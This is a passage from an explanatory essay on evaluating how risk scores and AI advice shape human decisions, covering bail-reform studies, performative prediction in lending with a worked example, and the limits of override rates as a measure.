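Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) shows why it matters how long a comparison runs. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Using data on more than a million criminal cases, Stevenson found that judges considerably changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court appearances and crime by released defendants also increased.

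An evaluation that stopped after the first few months would have exaggerated the law's lasting effect. The results also do not isolate the score's influence, because the law changed the default decision at the same time. In later work on bail decisions that addresses part of this problem, Albright found that a lenient recommendation has an effect separate from that of the prediction it is based on.

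Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found a similar pattern in Virginia, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high risk scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges continued to be lenient towards young defendants, whom the scores rated as high-risk but the judges considered less to blame. The judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. The scores in both states were far simpler than a current language model, so the size of these effects may not carry over. But a language model's influence might also fade, which is a good reason to measure it again a year or two after adoption.

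For a one-off decision such as the Birmingham ban, the only option may be to read the file. Its dates can show that an analysis came too late to affect the decision, but if the analysis arrived in time, they can't show what people would have done without it.

An investigator could test the influence of the AI's claims by giving the Birmingham police's letter to 100 safety officials from other cities and a version without the claims to another 100. The claims would look unimportant if 70 officials in the first group and 68 in the second favoured a ban, but they would be hard to dismiss if the figures were 70 and 40. However, these officials would be deciding without local councillors in the room or any responsibility for the result, so even a clear difference would show only that the claims could have influenced the group that made the actual decision.

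### Why outcomes can mislead

These comparisons are useful even when an organisation tracks how its decisions turned out. Outcomes are essential for judging an AI's accuracy, but they are misleading if the AI's advice affects them.

*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, analyses predictions that change what they predict. One of their examples is a lender that charges a borrower more interest because it expects him to default, which makes him more likely to default. Suppose 10% of a certain group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and every percentage point in the bank's forecast raises the interest rate enough to add half a point to defaults. If the forecast is *f*, the actual default rate is:

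10% + 0.5 × *f*

A forecast of 10% then leads to a default rate of 15%. The bank updates its forecast to 15%, and the default rate rises to 17.5%. If the bank keeps updating, the forecast settles at 20%, where the default rate is also 20%. Perdomo and colleagues call this forecast *performatively stable*, because retraining the model on the results no longer changes it. They proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if outcomes respond weakly enough to the prediction and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. In this example, the forecast settles as long as each additional percentage point in it adds less than one point to the default rate.

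An auditor who compared the forecast with the outcomes would find it perfectly calibrated, even though it caused half of the defaults. The bank could discover this by ignoring the forecast for a random sample of these borrowers and charging them the ordinary rate, at which only 10% would default.

A stable forecast does not always have the smallest error. Suppose the bank measures error by counting each default as 1 and each repaid loan as 0, then averaging the squared differences from the forecast. The stable forecast of 20% has an average error of 0.16. If the bank forecasts that nobody will default, 10% of borrowers do, and the average error is 0.10. The false forecast scores better because it makes the borrowers' behaviour easier to predict. A bank that rewarded its AI for a low error score could therefore encourage forecasts that the bank knows to be wrong.

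The Birmingham match had a looser version of the same problem. The police forecast disorder if Maccabi's fans came, and the resulting ban drew public criticism from the government. The committee heard that the publicity led the far-right activist Tommy Robinson to announce he would come to counter-protest, and that Chelsea-linked fans with a record of trouble might join him. Policing the match cost an estimated £2 million even without the away fans. Someone could cite these facts as proof that the match was always dangerous, although the ban had added to the danger.

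Nobody will know what would have happened if Maccabi's fans had attended, just as a recruiter never learns how rejected candidates would have performed. If the bank's AI wrongly advises against lending to 100 sound businesses a year and officers follow the advice, the default rate stays low and the AI looks careful, but no report shows the customers the bank lost.

One remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the AI would refuse. If the bank lends to 50 of them and 46 repay, the AI is probably too strict, though that depends on how much the bank loses on the four defaults. A bank can afford this test with £5,000 loans. It would be indefensible for a safety decision, such as whether to let a damaged aircraft take off, so there the organisation has to rely on tests and simulations.

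### Which measures to watch

Managers often watch the override rate, the share of cases in which staff reject the AI's recommendation, because the software records it automatically. But they can't tell from the rate alone whether staff are relying on the AI well. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 950 are right, and a reviewer overrides 50 of them, a rate of 5%. All 1,000 decisions are right if she overrides the 50 mistakes, but only 900 are right if she overrides 50 correct recommendations and misses every mistake.

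Changes in the override rate are also ambiguous. If it falls from 5% to 2%, the AI may have improved, the reviewer may have stopped checking, or the cases may have become easier. A high rate can mean that the reviewer knows things the AI doesn't, as the best bail judges seemed to, or just that the reviewer dislikes the AI.

As with the weight of advice, separate figures for right and wrong recommendations are more useful. In the first case above, the reviewer followed all of the right recommendations and none of the wrong ones. In the second, she followed about 95% of the right ones and all of the wrong ones. The bank needs to know the correct answers to calculate these figures. It could use old applications with known outcomes, or have experts judge a random sample of new ones without seeing the AI's recommendations.

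Neither figure measures whether the analysis changed the decision, because a reviewer who follows a correct recommendation might have reached the same answer alone. To measure that, the bank should compare how often staff reach the AI's conclusion with and without seeing its analysis, as in the trial where the figures were 80% and 64%. If the gap disappears, staff are either ignoring the analysis or have learned to reach the same conclusions without it, and the bank could ask whether it still needs to pay for the analysis. If the gap grows, the bank should first check whether staff are following more of the AI's mistakes.
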